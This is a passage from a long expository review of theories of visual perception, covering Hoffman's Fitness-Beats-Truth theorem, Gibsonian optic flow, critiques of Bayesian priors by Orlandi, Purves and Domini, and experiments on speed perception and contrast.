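percept 2: (1 × 20 + 1 × 4 + 3 × 3) / 5 = 6.6

so Fitness-only chooses percept 2 and does better. Truth loses because it ignores the one chance in five that percept 2 comes from the very nourishing food A. The observer who treated a probable bump as a possible hole in the path reasoned in the same way as Fitness-only.

In the theorem, two players compete for territories. The first takes its favourite and the second chooses from the rest. Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth if it does at least as well against either kind of opponent and better against at least one, in which case it will eventually take over a very large population. For n percepts, and over all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities, Prakash and colleagues put the probability of strict domination at no less than

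(n − 3) / (n − 1)

This is 0 for three percepts, 0.5 for five, 0.8 for eleven and 0.98 for a hundred and one, and it approaches 1 as the number of percepts grows. They argue that the result also holds when fitness functions change over time, since both strategies face the same function at any given moment.

The proof starts from the fact that no percept has a higher average fitness than the one Fitness-only picks. If Truth picks a different percept, Fitness-only dominates. To estimate how often the two strategies pick the same percept, Prakash and colleagues count n ways to agree and divide by the n(n − 1)/2 ways of pairing percepts. This gives 2/(n − 1), which they subtract from 1 to get the bound. This step is loose because those pairings are all pairs of different percepts, so they don't include the cases of agreement. It also treats the two picks as unrelated, although both depend on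 the same fitness function and the same posterior. If each percept had only one possible cause, the two strategies would always agree, so the bound can't hold for every world. The bound is most plausible when the world has many more states than the observer has percepts.

The abstract of the published version, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), states the result on the condition that perception involves inference to states of the objective world. Hoffman's group doesn't believe it does, so they take the theorem to show what goes wrong if one accepts the standard picture.

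### How often fitness preserves structure

Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020), in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, address the vocabulary question more directly. They imagine a creature that eats a substance called stuph and sees only light and dark grey. If more stuph is always better, the creature should see light grey for large amounts and dark grey for small ones, which preserves the order from less to more. If a medium amount is best, it should see light grey for medium amounts and dark grey for both extremes, which doesn't preserve the order. So natural selection favours order-preserving percepts when the payoff function, which assigns a fitness value to each world state, also preserves order. Many payoff functions don't. For example, too little or too much oxygen is fatal, and so is too little or too much blood glucose.

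They then ask what fraction of all possible payoff functions preserve a given structure. With n world states and m payoff values there are mⁿ functions. They exclude those that never reach the highest value, which leaves

mⁿ − (m − 1)ⁿ

For five states and five values, this gives 2,101 functions, about 7 per cent of which either never decrease or never increase. For ten of each, it gives about 6.5 billion, of which only about 97,000, or 0.0015 per cent, have this property. The fraction approaches zero as the numbers of states and values grow.

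They obtain the same limit for structures that correspond to rearranging and rotating objects. For example, suppose an object has twelve orientations, 30 degrees apart, and there are four payoff values that also form a cycle, with the lowest following the highest. About 16 million payoff functions reach the highest value, but only four functions in total preserve the cyclic structure. They last consider the division of a set into events, which is needed to define probabilities, and find that the fraction usually goes to zero there too. This goes further than the 2012 framework, in which probability was the only kind of structure that every perceptual map had to preserve.

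These fractions are probabilities only if every payoff function is equally likely. Prakash and colleagues defend this as the only unbiased choice, and argue that anyone who prefers another weighting must explain why natural selection would produce it. They also consider the possibility that many payoff functions nearly preserve the world's structure, which would make percepts nearly accurate. They reply that such functions would also nearly preserve countless structures that the world doesn't have. They don't conclude that percepts describe fitness accurately either, because a heuristic that uses few resources is good enough if it collects more points than its competitors.

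### From the theorems to space and objects

Hoffman and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion, that space-time is like a computer desktop and physical objects are like its icons. *Objects of consciousness* uses the example of a lion. Something in the world, W, triggers the percept, but it almost surely doesn't resemble a lion. Hoffman and colleagues would still run away, because they think we should take percepts of dangers such as snakes and cliffs seriously without taking them literally. In the same way, a file isn't blue just because its icon is, but dragging the icon to the bin can still lose a day's work.

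According to the theory, people can act successfully without an accurate model of the world. It describes a loop in which a percept leads to an action, the action changes the world, and the world produces a new percept. The observer doesn't know how the action changes the world or how the world produces the percept, but can learn which percepts tend to follow which actions and adjust future actions accordingly.

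An observer's percepts can change in a regular way as it acts without revealing the structure of the world. Suppose an observer has four percepts, north, east, south and west, and one action, a quarter turn to the right. Starting from north, four turns always bring back the percept north. But many world states might produce that percept, and four turns might lead to a different one each time, so that the world never returns to the state it started in. The observer would experience a rotation in a world that has no such symmetry. Hoffman and colleagues prove a general version called the Invention of Symmetry Theorem. When applied to the symmetries that physicists use to describe space and time, it is called the Invention of Space-Time Theorem.

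That theorem shows that an observer could perceive space in a world without it, but the same percepts could arise in a world with space, so the theorem gives no reason to think ours lacks it. The Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem doesn't settle the matter either, because its two strategies have the same percepts and differ only in how they choose between them. The 2020 results come closest, because they concern what structure payoff functions could pass on to percepts. But a conclusion about space also requires two claims about biology, that percepts have only the structure payoffs pass on and that the payoff functions of real animals are typical of all mathematically possible ones. Critics of the theory dispute both. Yet *Interfacing consciousness*, a later restatement of the theory, describes the probability that an apple is really there when someone sees one as "almost certainly zero".

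Hoffman and colleagues accept that the broader conclusion could be refuted. They say it implies that no object has a position when nobody perceives it, and that no object, including neurons, has any causal power. If either implication were false, the theory would be false too. They point out that some interpretations of quantum theory also deny that an unobserved electron has a position.

They also describe the theory as metaphysically neutral, because it assumes nothing about W except that its events have probabilities. The mathematics is neutral in that sense, but in the same paper they deny that there are public physical objects. They say that when two people look at a car, both interact with a shared reality that "doesn't remotely resemble a car". A framework that assumes almost nothing about W can't support that claim by itself, because it allows W to contain cars.

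## Accounts of vision that do without priors

Hoffman and his collaborators keep Bayes' rule but give up the claim that percepts describe the world. Other critics want to remove the prior. James Gibson and Nico Orlandi think that the light reaching the eye is far more informative than examples like shaded discs and foggy roads suggest, so vision has little need for prior expectations. Dale Purves and Fulvio Domini accept that images are ambiguous but deny that the brain responds by estimating what is probably there.

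### Gibson and the moving observer

Gibson, an American psychologist, set out his ecological approach in books published in 1966 and 1979. He held that animals perceive their surroundings directly, without the inference that Helmholtz thought perception needed. He also rejected the habit of starting the study of vision from a single static image. Surroundings have a regular structure, and as an animal moves, the light changes in ways that depend on the surfaces around it. Gibson called the features that stay constant through these changes invariants, and he held that animals perceive by picking them up.

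*Perception and Reality* (Purves, Morgenstern and Wojtach, 2015) describes one of J. J. Gibson's examples, the ratio between the image of an object and the image of the texture behind it. A car parked on paving stones might cover three stones at its base whether it is 10 metres away or 50, because the images of the car and the stones shrink by the same factor. An observer can therefore see how many stones wide the car is without first working out how far away it is.

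Optic flow, the streaming of the image caused by the observer's own movement, offers more. If a driver travels straight ahead without turning their eyes, every stationary point in the scene streams outward from one spot, which marks the direction of travel. The flow also contains information about distance. A car of width w at distance D casts an image of width x = l × w / D, as before. If the driver approaches at speed v, the image widens at a rate of l × w × v / D², and dividing the width by this rate gives

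x / (rate of widening) = D / v

This ratio is the time left before a collision. The width of the car cancels out, so the driver can judge when to brake without knowing the car's width or distance. Similar ratios work for every stationary point. If the driver would reach a tree in 2 seconds and a house in 6, the house is three times as far away.

The flow determines the layout of the scene but not its scale. Suppose the driver is travelling at 20 metres a second toward a stationary car 1.8 metres wide and 40 metres away. The image is widening at a rate of half its width per second, and the collision is 2 seconds away. A toy car 18 centimetres wide and 4 metres away, approached at 2 metres a second, would produce the same image at every moment. Scale is a single unknown for the whole scene, which is much less ambiguity than in a still photograph, where each point could be at any distance. People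 who can feel how fast they are walking can use that speed to work out the scale.

Optic flow also does not determine whether the observer or the scene is moving. In the 1970s the psychologists David Lee and Eric Aronson stood toddlers in a small room whose walls could slide while the floor stayed still. When the wall in front moved toward them, many staggered or fell backward, as if to correct a forward sway that had not happened. This is good evidence that optic flow guides balance, and it also shows that the children's visual systems treated the room as fixed.

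A Bayesian can accept nearly all of this by treating fixed rooms, rigid objects and evenly sized paving stones as assumptions in the generative model. The Bayesian would add that priors should matter little when the signal is this good. Gibson could answer that the stability of rooms is a fact about the environment, which the brain doesn't need to represent as well. But information in the light helps only if people use it. When people judge the shape of a rotating object, they seem to rely on how fast its points move and ignore changes in those speeds, which would help determine the object's depth.

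### Orlandi on where the hypotheses come from

In *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception*, the philosopher Orlandi defends a modern version of Gibson's position. Orlandi begins with a gap in the usual explanation of the shaded disc. The model compares two scenes, a bump lit from above and a dent lit from below. But if the image is compatible with infinitely many scenes, something must already have ruled out the others.

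Orlandi argues that priors can't have narrowed the hypotheses about the disc to a bump or a dent. The assumption that light comes from above applies to faces and staircases as much as to bumps, so it can't pick out bumps as candidates. People also have priors about many things, including colours and horizontal edges, and something has to select the ones relevant to the disc. Orlandi thinks only the incoming signal can do this. In our world, patterns of light like the disc usually come from bumps or dents, which is why the visual system considers those. Orlandi then asks why a signal that can reduce infinitely many hypotheses to two can't reduce them to one. On this view, the disc is ambiguous only in principle, or in a laboratory.

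The philosopher Michael Rescorla has objected that an explanation may rely on something it does not explain. A physicist can explain a planet's acceleration by the force on it without explaining the force. Orlandi replies that the hypothesis space is different, because explaining its origin raises the same puzzle of how the visual system gets from an ambiguous image to a few possibilities.

Orlandi proposes studying natural scene statistics, the measured regularities of real environments. Researchers have found, for example, that neighbouring bits of edge with similar orientations usually belong to the same contour, and people tend to see them as one contour. Orlandi thinks this regularity explains what people see, so a prior that mirrors it adds nothing to the explanation.

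The argument is persuasive about the hypothesis space but weaker about the choice between the last two hypotheses, which fit the disc equally well. If light comes from above in 80 per cent of scenes, 80 of every 100 such images come from bumps. That figure is a fact about the environment, as Orlandi says, but it is also the posterior probability of a bump, and it depends on how common each kind of lighting is. The account locates these frequencies in the world rather than in the observer's head, but the visual system still has to reflect them somehow.

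Orlandi treats priors as biases of the visual system. A bias is a feature of a system that makes some transitions more likely than others, such as a connection through which activity in one group of neurons raises the chance of activity in another. Plants that grow toward light have biases without knowing anything about the sun. Representations, by contrast, guide action, can be wrong, and can stand for things that are absent. Orlandi accepts that percepts are representations but denies that priors are. People can't report their assumption that light comes from above or use it in other kinds of thinking, and knowing that an illusion is an illusion doesn't make it go away. A successful Bayesian model also doesn't prove that inference is taking place, since researchers have built one for cells in the retinas of salamanders and rabbits.

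Jakob Hohwy, a philosopher who defends Bayesian theories of the brain, replied to Orlandi that a very strong prior needs only a little evidence to determine what is perceived, so perception would look driven by the signal even if it depended on the prior. He added that Bayesian biases are not arbitrary. Their strength depends on the evidence already gathered, and how much they count depends on the reliability of the new signal. A rule such as "reduce every reading by a fifth" is right for flashes at only one level of noise. A system with a prior can adjust to a new level of noise, whereas a system of biases would need a separate bias for each level. To find out which kind of system people have, researchers need to vary the noise in experiments, and it is difficult to infer a prior from people's behavior.

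### Purves and the ranking of images

Purves, who with Yang had compared perceived distance with laser scans, later went further than Orlandi with a theory that he and his colleagues call "wholly empirical". They argue that the light from a surface depends on its reflectance (the share of light it reflects), the illumination and other factors, which no animal can measure separately. An animal therefore can't learn how common each reflectance is, so it has no Bayesian prior over reflectances to use. They propose that percepts depend instead on how often patterns occur in images and on whether the resulting behaviour helped animals survive.

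Their main example is an old illusion in which a grey square on a dark background looks lighter than an identical square on a light background. Yang and Purves searched a database of natural images for places that resembled each background and recorded the luminance (the amount of light) in the middle. Nearby points in natural images tend to have similar luminance, so the centres were mostly dark in dark surroundings and light in light ones. The theory holds that how light a square looks depends on where its luminance ranks among the centres that occur in the same surroundings.

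Suppose, for illustration, that the squares have a luminance of 60 units and the backgrounds 40 and 80. Suppose also that in natural images, the luminance of a centre follows a bell curve whose mean is the luminance of its background, with a standard deviation of 20. A centre of 60 units is then brighter than 84 per cent of the centres found on the dark background, but only 16 per cent of those found on the light one. The same luminance ranks differently on the two backgrounds, so the squares look different.

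A Bayesian would explain the illusion as a result of the visual system estimating reflectance. If surfaces reflect 40 per cent of the light on average, a background of 40 units suggests an illumination of 100, and a background of 80 suggests 200. The squares would then reflect 60 per cent and 30 per cent, so the one on the dark background should again look lighter. (A fuller model would also allow for uncertainty about the background.) Orlandi's own explanation uses Yang and Purves's data but is closer to the Bayesian one, because it refers to the surfaces and lighting that usually cause such an image. Purves and colleagues refer only to luminances. A rank among past images can be more or less useful, but it cannot be right or wrong, as a Bayesian estimate of reflectance can.

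The two explanations also predict different changes in lightness for equal increases in luminance. On the dark background, raising the luminance of the centre from 40 to 50 raises its rank from 50 to 69 per cent, but raising it from 80 to 90 raises its rank only from 97.7 to 99.4 per cent. The estimated reflectance rises by 10 percentage points each time. Wei and Stocker's observer also starts from a rank but then uses Bayes' rule to turn it back into an angle, whereas Purves holds that we see the rank itself.

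Purves and colleagues report that the same approach accounts for other effects, including how a line's apparent length changes with its orientation (a horizontal line looks shortest). Simple artificial networks that evolved to rank luminance patterns also developed units that respond in opposite ways to light in the middle of a region and light around it, like neurons early in the visual pathway. Purves and colleagues acknowledge that their images came from a limited range of environments and that they ignored what people choose to look at.

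Purves and colleagues' argument against priors is weaker than the evidence for their predictions. They rely on evolution to give animals useful circuits, although no animal ever measures a reflectance. Evolution could give animals a prior over reflectances in the same way, by favouring those whose estimates led to better actions. Purves and colleagues also derive their predictions about lightness from frequencies alone, but ranking by frequency is useful when more of something is steadily better or worse, not in general. In Hoffman and Singh's example of the territories, it would be the same as ranking by quantity, which did no better than chance.

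### Domini's rule for combining depth cues

Domini, a psychologist at Brown University, attacks the part of Bayesian vision science with the most precise experimental support. People judge depth from several cues, such as the way texture is compressed on a slanted surface, and binocular disparity, the difference between the images in the two eyes. According to the standard model, each cue gives an estimate that is noisy but accurate on average, and the brain combines them as

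estimate = (J₁ × z₁ + J₂ × z₂) / (J₁ + J₂)

where z₁ and z₂ are the depths suggested by the two cues and J₁ and J₂ are their precisions. The formula is the one for the flash of light, with a cue in place of the prior. Landy, Banks and Knill (2011) argue that a sensible rule has to take account of each cue's uncertainty, which changes with circumstances. Disparity, for example, becomes less reliable at greater distances, while texture does not.

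Domini (2023), in *The case against probabilistic inference*, drops the precisions. In his theory, a cue gives almost the same estimate every time, and the estimate is proportional to the true depth z but usually wrong. With two cues, z₁ = k₁ × z and z₂ = k₂ × z, where k₁ and k₂ are the strengths of the cues. A surface with an irregular, plaster-like texture has a weaker texture cue than one with polka dots, so it looks flatter. In the standard model its depth would instead be harder to judge consistently. The brain combines the cues as if they were two sides of a right angle:

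estimate = √(z₁² + z₂²) = z × √(k₁² + k₂²)

The rule is meant to make perceived depth respond strongly to real depth and weakly to lighting, surface material and viewing distance, which change the strengths of the cues. Suppose the strengths vary independently from scene to scene, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. For the same surface, the depths given by a cue with a strength of 1 vary by 20 per cent, and those given by a cue with a strength of 0.8 vary by 25 per cent. The rule combines the two into a strength of √(1 + 0.64) = 1.28, which still varies by about 0.2, or 16 per cent. For small variations, no weighted sum of the two cues can do better, and the rule does this without estimating how strong each cue is in the current image. But it works this well only if the brain first scales the cues so that their strengths vary equally, which requires some long-run knowledge of how variable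 each one is.

The table shows what the rules predict for a surface 10 millimetres deep, with invented strengths of 0.8 for texture and 1 for disparity. The middle row includes a common Bayesian reply, that experimenters usually show surfaces on a flat screen and viewers can tell from details such as uniform focus that the screen is flat. Here the screen counts as a cue to zero depth that is as precise as texture, and disparity is twice as precise as either.

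| Rule | Texture alone | Disparity alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 10 mm | 10 mm | 10 mm |
| Weighted average, including the flat screen | 5 mm | 6.7 mm | 7.5 mm |
| Domini's rule | 8 mm | 10 mm | 12.8 mm |

Jovan Kemp (not the Kemp of the lighthouse study), Cesanek and Domini (2023) tested these predictions in *Perceiving depth from texture and disparity cues*. Eleven people, including the three researchers, looked at wavy surfaces between 2.5 and 15 millimetres deep from 40 or 80 centimetres away, and adjusted a flat wavy line until its height matched the depth they saw. Surfaces with both cues looked deeper than surfaces with either cue alone. Domini's rule predicted the strength of the combined cues from the strength of each cue alone, with no adjustable parameters. The best-fitting line between predicted and measured strengths had a slope of 0.96, where 1 would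 be perfect, although individuals scattered around it (the correlation was 0.79). People also overestimated depth in five of the six combinations of cue and distance. The flatness of the screen can't explain this, since it would make surfaces look shallower.

### Do thresholds measure noise?

The best evidence for the weighted average comes from discrimination thresholds for depth. If a threshold measures the noise in an estimate, the thresholds T₁ and T₂ for two cues should predict the threshold T for both:

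1/T² = 1/T₁² + 1/T₂²

If two cues have thresholds of 2 and 3 millimetres, their combined threshold should be 1.7 millimetres. Many experiments have found such an improvement. *Cue combination for depth perception in macular degeneration*, a 2026 study, still divides thresholds by 0.674 to convert them into noise and then applies the standard rule.

Domini interprets thresholds differently. In a typical experiment, people see two surfaces one after the other and have to remember the first. If memory blurs perceived depth by an amount m, the second surface has to look deeper by about m before people notice a difference. A cue of strength k turns a real difference of T into a perceived difference of k × T, so the threshold is m / k. A strong cue gives a small threshold because it exaggerates differences. Two cues together have strength √(k₁² + k₂²), and substituting m / T for each strength gives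 the same formula as the standard model. Decades of threshold measurements therefore can't support one theory over the other when both surfaces contain the same cues.

Eight of the eleven participants also did a threshold experiment. Two cues together gave smaller thresholds than either cue alone, and the theories predicted the results about equally well. But thresholds were smaller where the first experiment had found stronger cues, as Domini's theory requires. The standard model gives no reason to expect this relationship, because it treats the average depth people see and the noise in what they see as separate quantities.

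A sharper test uses different cues in the two surfaces. If thresholds measure noise, they should depend on the cues in both. If Domini is right, they should depend only on the surface whose depth the experimenter varies, because the other one always looks the same. Domini reports data that follow his prediction, though he shows only one representative observer for the comparison of one cue with two. He also reports two studies in which people adjusted the disparity of one surface until it looked as deep as another surface defined by motion. They set the disparity to a much smaller depth than the motion surface had, and the ratio of the two thresholds predicted the difference. MacKenzie, Murray and Wilcox tested an earlier version of the theory in 2008 and judged it inconsistent with how people perceive depth. Domini and Caudek disputed their test in *The intrinsic constraint model and Fechnerian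 sensory scaling* (2009).

The standard model also predicts that people's settings will vary less when both cues are present, but Kemp, Cesanek and Domini found no overall difference in variability between the cues. Comparing a surface with a flat line is difficult, though, and errors in the comparison could hide a modest improvement in the estimate, which weakens this evidence against the model.

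### Flat screens and the Bayesian reply

If the flat-screen explanation is right, a stronger cue to flatness should make surfaces look shallower still. Seven people viewed pictures of the textured surfaces with one eye or with both. Using both eyes adds a reliable signal that the picture is flat, yet it did not reduce the depth they saw. Seven other people viewed surfaces defined by disparity, covered either with tiny dots or with large round spots that looked like a flat pattern, and again there was no clear difference. The data from the first experiment were about five times as probable if there was no difference as if there was one. For the second experiment the ratio was only about 2.4, which is very weak evidence.

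These results count against the simple weighted average more than against Bayesian models in general. Yuille and Kersten point out that the average is a special case, which assumes independent cues and Gaussian probabilities. Knill (2007), in *Robust cue integration*, regards it as a reasonable approximation when cues suggest similar values. When a flat screen shows a picture of a deep surface, the cues disagree greatly, and a Bayesian observer might ignore one of them. But if the observer ignores the flatness of the screen, that flatness can't explain why surfaces with one cue look shallow. A Bayesian could instead assume a prior for flat surfaces, which would reduce perceived depth more with one cue than with two, whatever the screen showed. This prior wouldn't explain the overestimates. An observer who thought the screen was farther away than it was would overestimate depth from disparity,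 because the depth implied by a given disparity grows with the square of the distance. But this wouldn't explain why texture alone made surfaces look too deep.

A Bayesian model could probably fit all of these results with enough assumptions of this kind, but Domini's theory needs fewer. However, the samples are small, and Domini does not explain how the brain gets a depth estimate from each cue. Campagnoli, Hung and Domini (2022), in *Explicit and implicit depth-cue integration*, used real objects, which are a better test than screens, to ask whether the extra depth comes from combining cues or from the display. They again found that people saw more depth when more cues were present. Scarfe (2022), in *Experimentally disambiguating models of sensory cue integration*, notes that the standard model has many alternatives, so results that fit it may fit its rivals equally well.

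### Ambiguity, priors and accuracy

The four accounts reject different parts of the Bayesian story.

| Account | Denies that images are ambiguous? | Denies priors? | Denies that accuracy is the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibson | Yes, for an observer moving through a natural environment | Yes | No |
| Orlandi | Yes, except in principle and in artificial displays | Denies that the brain represents them, but accepts biases that do similar work | No |
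| Purves | No | Yes | Yes |
| Domini | No | Yes, and also estimates of reliability | Yes |

Purves and Domini disagree about how much of the world's structure perception preserves. For Domini, a surface that is twice as deep looks twice as deep under the same viewing conditions. Perception therefore preserves the order of depths, which makes his observer something like Hoffman and Singh's weak critical realist. For Purves, perception can fail to preserve even order, because a patch can look lighter than one in different surroundings while reflecting less light.

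## Do people's priors match the environment?

The claim that the prior equals the frequencies of scenes looks like the easiest of the standard account's five assumptions to test. A researcher measures how often each kind of scene occurs, infers from people's judgements how often they expect it, and compares the two. The two agree closely for orientation, where the edges in photographs and the priors of five observers peaked at the same angles. They agree more loosely for distance. Speed and lighting are more disputed. People behave as if they expected slow movement and light from above, but researchers disagree about whether those expectations produce what people see, and about which environment people could have learned them from.

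### How a prior for slow speeds works

A faint pattern seems to move more slowly than a bold one moving at the same speed. Peter Thompson measured this effect in 1982, and it may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, showed that an observer who expects slow movement would make the same mistake.

Their observer works from changes in brightness. When stripes drift past a fixed point on the retina, the brightness there changes at a rate that depends on the speed and on how steeply the stripes shade from light to dark. The observer looks for the speed that best connects the steepness to the change, but noise of a fixed size disturbs the measurement. Halving the contrast, which is the difference between the light and dark stripes, halves the steepness everywhere. A speed that is wrong by 1 degree per second then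 predicts a change only half as far from the real one, so the noise hides the error more easily and the likelihood becomes twice as wide. The prior is a bell curve centred on zero speed, so a wider likelihood moves the posterior further toward zero, just as noisier readings of the flash moved it toward straight ahead. For stripes of contrast c, the model's equation reduces to

perceived speed = true speed × c² / (c² + k)

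where k grows with the noise and shrinks as the prior gets broader. Setting k to 0.01 (an invented value) gives these results for stripes that really move at 4 degrees per second:

| Contrast | Perceived speed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3.9 |
| 40% | 3.8 |
| 20% | 3.2 |
| 10% | 2.0 |

The same prior also explains errors of direction, including the thin, faint rhombus that moves horizontally but seems to slide diagonally. Only the part of a straight edge's motion at right angles to the edge is visible. Suppose the rhombus moves to the right and its two pairs of edges face 50 and 70 degrees below horizontal. A diagonal motion at half the true speed, 60 degrees below horizontal, differs from the visible motion of each pair of edges by only 15 per cent of the true speed. In a fat rhombus whose edges face 45 degrees above and below horizontal, any motion at half speed differs by at least 35 per cent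 on average. Noise in a faint image easily hides the smaller discrepancy, and the slower motion has the higher prior probability.

Weiss and colleagues fitted a single parameter, the ratio of the noise to the width of the prior, by hand for each experiment. Changing it a hundredfold left the pattern of predictions for the rhombus intact, and no value made the model predict that people see thin rhombuses more accurately than fat ones. The model predicted the sizes of the errors less well. In the experiments, the apparent slowing depended mostly on the ratio of the two contrasts. In the table, the model predicts that a pattern at 40 per cent contrast looks only 4 per cent slower than one at 80, but that one at 10 per cent looks 38 per cent slower than one at 20, although the ratio is the same. Weiss and colleagues improved the fit by letting the visual system's response level off as contrast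 increases.

They also conceded that they had no direct evidence for the prior. The best support at the time was indirect. According to the review *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, the model was more accurate on average with the prior than without it when its input resembled natural scenes.

### The prior people seem to have, and the speeds they meet

The amount of slowing alone can't reveal the prior, because a steep prior with precise senses can make a pattern look as slow as a shallow prior with noisy senses does. Stocker and Simoncelli (2006), in *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception*, separated the two by also measuring how much people's answers varied. If an observer reports the most probable speed, the bias is σ² × the slope of ln(prior), as with tilted lines, where σ is the standard deviation of the readings. Suppose readings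 of a pattern moving at 4 degrees per second have a standard deviation of 1 degree per second, and the pattern looks 0.5 degrees per second too slow. The logarithm of the prior must then fall by 0.5 for each extra degree per second, so the observer considers 5 degrees per second about 61 per cent as probable as 4.

Five people chose the faster of two drifting patterns, at contrasts between 5 and 80 per cent and reference speeds between 0.5 and 12 degrees per second. The prior inferred for each person was highest at the slowest speed and fell steadily as speed increased. None of the priors was a bell curve. In the middle of the speed range they followed a power law, which falls much more gently at high speeds than a bell curve does, and they all flattened at the slow end. With 18 adjustable numbers, the model fitted each person's answers nearly as well as 72 separate curves with 144 adjustable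 numbers. For one person, models with a bell-curve prior did hardly better than chance. The five people also differed in how strongly contrast affected them.

Stocker and Simoncelli did not compare these priors with measured speeds, because the relevant speeds are those of images on the retina, which depend on how the body, head and eyes move. The closest surveys at the time came from computer vision. In *On the Spatial Statistics of Optical Flow*, Roth and Black (2005) combined scanned depths of real scenes with recorded camera movements. They found that slow image motion was by far the most common, and that fast motion was much more common than a bell curve would predict. This distribution has the same general shape as the inferred priors, but a camera does not follow objects as eyes do, so speeds on the retina may differ.

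Burge and Geisler (2015), in *Optimal speed estimation in natural image movies predicts human performance*, took gaze into account by calculating image speeds for someone who walks at 3 miles an hour while fixating a point in a laser-scanned scene. A simplified version shows how much this matters. Let three objects stand straight out to the side of the walker, at 7, 20 and 150 metres. Their image speeds, in degrees per second, are:

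| Where the walker looks | Object at 7 m | Object at 20 m | Object at 150 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight out, without following anything | 11.0 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| At the object 20 m away | 7.1 | 0 | 3.3 |
| At the object 7 m away | 0 | 7.1 | 10.5 |

The same walk through the same scene produces three different sets of speeds. Whatever the walker follows with their eyes stays still at the centre of gaze, so slow speeds should be most common there. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (Beatson, Metzger and Toscani, 2026) describes how selective people's gaze is. Someone making a sandwich, for example, looks at almost nothing except the jar, knife, bread and hands. Stocker and Simoncelli showed their patterns 6 degrees to either side of the centre of gaze and suspect that the priors they found apply only to that part of the retina.

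Burge and Geisler built the most accurate speed estimator they could for natural films. Its performance predicted people's after adjustment by a single number for how efficiently people used the information. This is good evidence that human speed perception suits natural images, but weaker evidence about the prior, because the prior is only one part of the estimator.

People's explicit judgments of natural speed are imprecise. In *Perceiving Natural Speed in Natural Movies*, Kobayashi and Motoyoshi (2019) altered the speed of 22 films and found that, for most of them, viewers accepted changes of up to a factor of two as natural. Viewers were stricter about moving bodies and falling objects, which suggests that people have more precise expectations for some events than a single prior over all speeds would allow.

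Senna, Parise and Ernst (2015), in *Hearing in slow-motion*, found that people also underestimate the speed of unreliable moving sounds. The signals that reach the ears could have quite different speeds from those that reach the eyes, so they suggest that the nervous system may learn how objects move and apply the same expectation to both senses. If so, retinal speeds would be the wrong comparison for the prior.

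### Faint patterns that look faster

A prior for slow speeds should never make anything look faster, but Thompson's 1982 experiment suggested that low-contrast patterns look faster than high-contrast ones when more than about 8 stripes pass each point every second. Ten years later, he and Leland Stone could not get reliable answers at such rates. Thompson, Brooks and Hammett (2005, *Speed can go up as well as down at low contrast*) then confirmed the original finding and explained it with a ratio model that has no prior.

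The ratio model has two channels, one more sensitive to slow patterns and the other to fast ones. Perceived speed is the fast channel's response divided by the slow channel's. Both responses level off as contrast rises. For illustration, suppose a channel's response to contrast c is s × c / (s × c + 0.1), where the sensitivity s is 1 for the channel's preferred speed and 0.2 otherwise.

| Pattern | Slow channel | Fast channel | Ratio |
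|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, 70% contrast | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Slow, 10% contrast | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Fast, 70% contrast | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Fast, 10% contrast | 0.17 | 0.50 | 3.0 |

Lowering the contrast weakens the less sensitive channel more. The ratio therefore halves for the slow pattern, which looks slower, and doubles for the fast one, which looks faster.

Hassan and Hammett (2015), in *Perceptual biases are inconsistent with Bayesian encoding of speed*, looked for a case where the two theories predict different results. They asked five people to match the speeds of stripes at 10 and 70 per cent contrast, on a bright screen and again through dark filters. Without the filters, the faint stripes looked slower at rates up to 8 stripes per second and faster at 16. With the filters, the apparent slowing was weaker, and the change from slower to faster came at a lower rate. The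 ratio model predicts both differences if dim light weakens the slow channel more than the fast one, as recordings from the monkey visual system suggest. Hassan and Hammett argue that a Bayesian observer should show the same slowing with and without the filters.

They also compared discrimination thresholds. The Bayesian explanation works only if faint patterns produce noisier readings, which should make speeds harder to tell apart. But the thresholds were about the same at both contrasts. This conflicts with Stocker and Simoncelli, whose inferred noise rose as contrast fell. A sample of five people can't rule out a small difference, though one large enough to explain the slowing would probably have been visible.

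Yu, Kemp and Domini (2026), in *Does contrast modulate estimation noise in visual speed perception?*, tested directly whether contrast changes the noise by pairing patterns of different contrast, as Domini had paired surfaces with different depth cues. If contrast changes only the noise, the threshold for comparing a faint pattern with a bold one should be the same whichever pattern the computer adjusts. But thresholds were larger when the adjusted pattern was faint, whatever the contrast of the fixed one. Yu and colleagues conclude that contrast may change how strongly perceived speed responds to real speed. The slow-speed prior predicts part of this result. In the earlier table, stripes at 10 per cent contrast seem to move at half their real speed, so their real speed has to change twice as much for people to see the same change. However, noise in the fixed pattern should also make the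 comparison harder, and the fixed pattern's contrast made no difference to the threshold.

Defenders of a slow-speed prior can question whether the reversal is real. Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès (2014), in *Contrast dependency and prior expectations in human speed perception*, tested six people at rates of up to 24 stripes per second. Faint patterns looked faster to only one person, in one condition, and the effect was not statistically reliable. Sotiropoulos and colleagues found no difference in method that would explain why some laboratories see the reversal and others don't. They suggest that people who can't tell which of two patterns is faster may choose the bolder one.

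The Bayesian model still couldn't fully account for their own results. The slowing shrank as speed increased when they compared contrasts of 3 and 15 per cent, but grew when they compared 15 and 95 per cent. One prior for all contrasts can't produce both trends. Feeding the output of a ratio model into the Bayesian one raised the share of the variation it explained from 78 to 85 per cent, but Hassan and Hammett object that the adjusted channels are no longer physiologically plausible.

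Stocker and Simoncelli also argued that if faint, fast patterns did look faster, their model could fit this with a prior that rises at high speeds. The model would still follow Bayes' rule, but its prior would not match the environment, because it would treat very fast movement as more common than fairly fast movement, and surveys of image motion have found the opposite.

### Contrast as a clue to speed

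In *But Still It Moves*, Rideaux and Welchman (2020) accept that people have learned something about the world from natural images, but they think it is a link between speed and contrast. Neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so the view through a small window changes little when the window moves slowly across the photograph and more when it moves fast. Across 5,000 short sequences, they found that faster movement went with greater variation in brightness.

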